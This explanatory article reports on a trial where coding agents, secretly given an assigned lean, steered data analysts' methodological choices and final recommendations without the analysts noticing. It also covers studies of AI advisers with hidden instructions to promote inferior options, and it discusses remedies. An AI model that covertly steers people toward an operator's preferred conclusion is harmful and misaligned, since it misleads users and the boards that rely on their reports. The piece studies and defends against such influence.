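The agent had less direct influence on the final recommendation. When it favoured extending the service, 54% of analysts recommended that, compared with 36% when it favoured ending the service. Herdağdelen and colleagues estimated the effect at 17 points, which could be due to chance (p = 0.069). They also tested whether the lean led analysts to recommend a policy that their own estimate didn't support. Such recommendations were 23 points more common, but this could also be due to chance (p = 0.110).

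By that stage, the analysts had an estimate, and the board's threshold largely determined what to recommend. But the estimate depended on the four earlier decisions, each of which could move it by several points. In an exploratory analysis, the leans on those decisions alone correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations to extend or end the service, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation.

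The 82% figure needs confirmation, because the researchers hadn't planned this analysis as a main test and had at most 50 recommendations. Still, the mechanism is plausible. An operator that wanted Harwick's analyst to endorse the congestion charge might only need the agent to favour the traffic measures and comparison methods that make the charge look effective, without mentioning the charge itself.

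### How the analysts explained their choices

Afterwards, the researchers asked the analysts why they had chosen each option, without letting them reread the conversation. In their answers, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and 15% mentioned the agent. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. According to KIberblick, nobody suspected that someone had assigned the agent its position.

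新智元 quotes Alex Imas of Google DeepMind as calling this classic subconscious manipulation, which seems too strong. The agent argued openly and gave real reasons, and the analysts recalled most of their decisions accurately. The survey asked why they chose an option, not where they got the idea, and someone the agent had persuaded fairly could well repeat its argument without mentioning the agent. Some overlap would occur anyway because there are only a few standard arguments for measuring yield per hectare, but that doesn't explain the near-verbatim passages.

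The missing mentions matter more to whoever reads the report. Greenfields' board would see a professional's reasons for each choice but couldn't tell that many of those reasons came from the agent. The analysts' confidence wouldn't help the board either, since those who followed the agent on all four decisions averaged 71 out of 100 and those who departed from it at least once averaged 73.

Experts were poor judges of what influenced them long before AI agents. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which researchers showed estate agents and undergraduates property listings with altered prices. The prices swayed the estate agents' valuations as much as the students'. The students admitted this, but the estate agents largely denied it and credited their own judgement.

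### Did the analysts defer too much?

Following the agent was not in itself a mistake, because the researchers chose options that were all defensible. Studies of overreliance on AI usually count how often people accept a wrong recommendation, so that measure doesn't apply here. In 77% of the decisions, the agent named its preferred option before the analyst had taken a position, and the researchers think many analysts had no opinion at that point. Someone with no preference can sensibly choose an option after hearing a good reason for it.

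However, the analysts had heard arguments for only one side. They would have had good reason to ask for the other side's arguments if they had known that a coin flip decided the agent's side and that the agent would have argued the other just as well. In 39% of the decisions, they neither took a position of their own nor asked about alternatives. This figure is better evidence of undue deference than the 86%, because it measures how often analysts didn't look for the missing arguments.

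The trial's fifty participants were enough to establish a 72-point effect but not a 17-point one. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) reports that research experience, self-rated expertise, education and trust in AI didn't reliably reduce the agent's influence. With so few people, only a large difference would have been visible, so experience may still offer some protection.

The researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had begun. Registration is meant to keep researchers from choosing an analysis after seeing the results. The delay is unlikely to explain the main finding, which rests on coin flips and a simple comparison, but it is a reason to be more cautious about the smaller effects.

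The cooperative was also fictional and its data synthetic, so a poor recommendation would have hurt nobody. The analysts knew the methods but not the subject, and almost a third had worked in analysis for two years or less. Harwick's own traffic analyst, who would have to defend the result to the council, might resist the agent's lean more.

All 50 analysts worked with an agent that had been told to take sides, so the trial doesn't show how much an ordinary agent would have influenced them. But even without an assigned lean, the agent chose the same five options in 91% of runs. Leans assigned by coin flip pushed different analysts in different directions, whereas a default preference would push them all the same way. According to IT之家, the researchers warned that many teams using one model could reach a false consensus, including in reviews of AI safety.

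### The analysts who worked without an agent

Another 11 analysts did the same task without AI. Reviewers who didn't know which reports had involved the agent found serious errors in method or code in six of these 11 reports, compared with three of the 50 from analysts who had used it. The analysts without AI took a median of 90 minutes, compared with 65 for those who used the agent.

These figures suggest that giving up the agent could add more errors than its lean does, but the comparison is weak. The 11 people had chosen to work without AI, so they may have differed from the others in skill or habits. With so few people, their error rate of 55% is also compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 23% to 83%.

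Other evidence points the opposite way. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma et al., 2026) reports on 20 professionals who did a data-science hiring test with the same agent. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often split the task into parts and checked the agent's output, and they completed less as a result.

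The two results don't contradict each other, because Ma and colleagues compared only people who had an agent. An agent may prevent many coding errors on average and still let a careless user submit bad work. Neither result bears much on leans, because checking for errors won't flag a defensible choice.

### When the advice is worse

Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sabour, Liu and colleagues, published in September 2026 in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. In the experiment, 233 people consulted AI advisers about ordinary decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy or how to handle a fight with a friend. Each decision had one good option and three clearly inferior ones. Some advisers had a hidden instruction to promote an inferior option, and some of these also had a set of influence tactics.

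The steered advisers multiplied the odds that people would prefer the bad option by roughly five to eight. Preferences shifted by up to 38 percentage points in the financial decisions and 20 in the emotional ones. In the financial decisions, 86.8% and 78.9% of people called the two steered advisers helpful, compared with 97.5% for the neutral one. So people can follow a lean that works against them and still find the advice helpful. But the advisers were free to promote a product that didn't exist, while Anthropic's agent had to stay honest.

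### Chatbots and voters

Experiments on political opinion have found smaller effects. Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Often Politically Extreme*, randomly assigned some American voters to discuss political issues with a chatbot. Those voters became up to 5 percentage points more likely to express the chatbot's preference. Voters who followed the news or knew language models well were no less affected.

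The 5 points and the 72 points measure different things. Voters often start a conversation with opinions they have held for years, while many of the analysts had no opinion on how to weight a farm. The analysts also needed the agent's help to finish the work, and disagreeing with it took time. An assigned lean probably has the most influence on technical choices that people don't think of as political.

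Operators can make a chatbot more persuasive on political questions too. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested 19 models on 707 political issues with almost 77,000 people. Training a model for persuasion increased its effect by as much as 51%, and changing its prompt by as much as 27%. These increases are relative, so a 27% gain would raise an effect of 8 points to about 10. Using a larger model or tailoring the arguments to the person made less difference.

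The models persuaded people largely by supplying a lot of information. But the researchers checked more than 466,000 of the models' claims and found that the methods that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate. If Harwick's council told its assistant to win residents over with as many facts as possible, the council might gain some support for the charge but also spread more false claims. The Anthropic trial shows that banning falsehoods wouldn't remove the influence, since an honest agent can still choose which facts to emphasise.

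### Reducing the influence

Herdağdelen and colleagues suggest that agents could ask for the person's view before giving their own. In the 38 cases where analysts had already stated a preference, the agent's lean moved the final choice by 53 points, compared with 72 across all decisions. This rough comparison suggests that asking first might help somewhat but would leave most of the influence in place. It may also overstate the benefit, because people who volunteer an opinion probably hold it more firmly than people who are asked for one.

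The researchers also suggest having the agent give the best argument for each option. This would directly address the one-sidedness, though the trial didn't test it. An operator that wants a lean has no reason to add this instruction, but analysts can ask for the opposing case themselves. They should read it carefully, because an agent with a lean may argue less well for the other side. A second agent without the operator's prompt might do better, although it would have its own defaults.

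Turner recommends using AGENTS.md, a file of standing instructions for coding agents, to make the agent point out each judgement call and explain why a competent analyst might choose differently. Turner also wants analysts to be able to say how the conclusion would change under the alternatives. A multiverse analysis would show this. The farm study had four decisions with two options each, so the analysis would need only 16 combinations. If 15 of them cleared the board's threshold, the agent's lean would hardly matter. If eight did, the analyst could show the board which choices decided the result and ask what the board meant by productivity.

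This seems the most dependable remedy, because it doesn't require anyone to resist a good argument. But it works only if somebody has noticed all the decisions, and an agent with a lean could leave one off the list.

Organisations often treat a signature as proof that a person judged independently. Herdağdelen and colleagues think signatures are becoming weaker evidence of this, and that teams should decide which choices need a person's own judgement and allow time for those choices. KIberblick adds that people should write down their own inclination before prompting the agent, then record which alternatives it offered and which ones they checked themselves.

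Asking people how much the agent influenced them probably won't be enough, given how rarely the analysts mentioned it. Harwick's council could instead measure the influence by giving its analysts, with their consent, agents with randomly assigned leans on a practice dataset and counting how often each analyst's choices matched their agent's lean.
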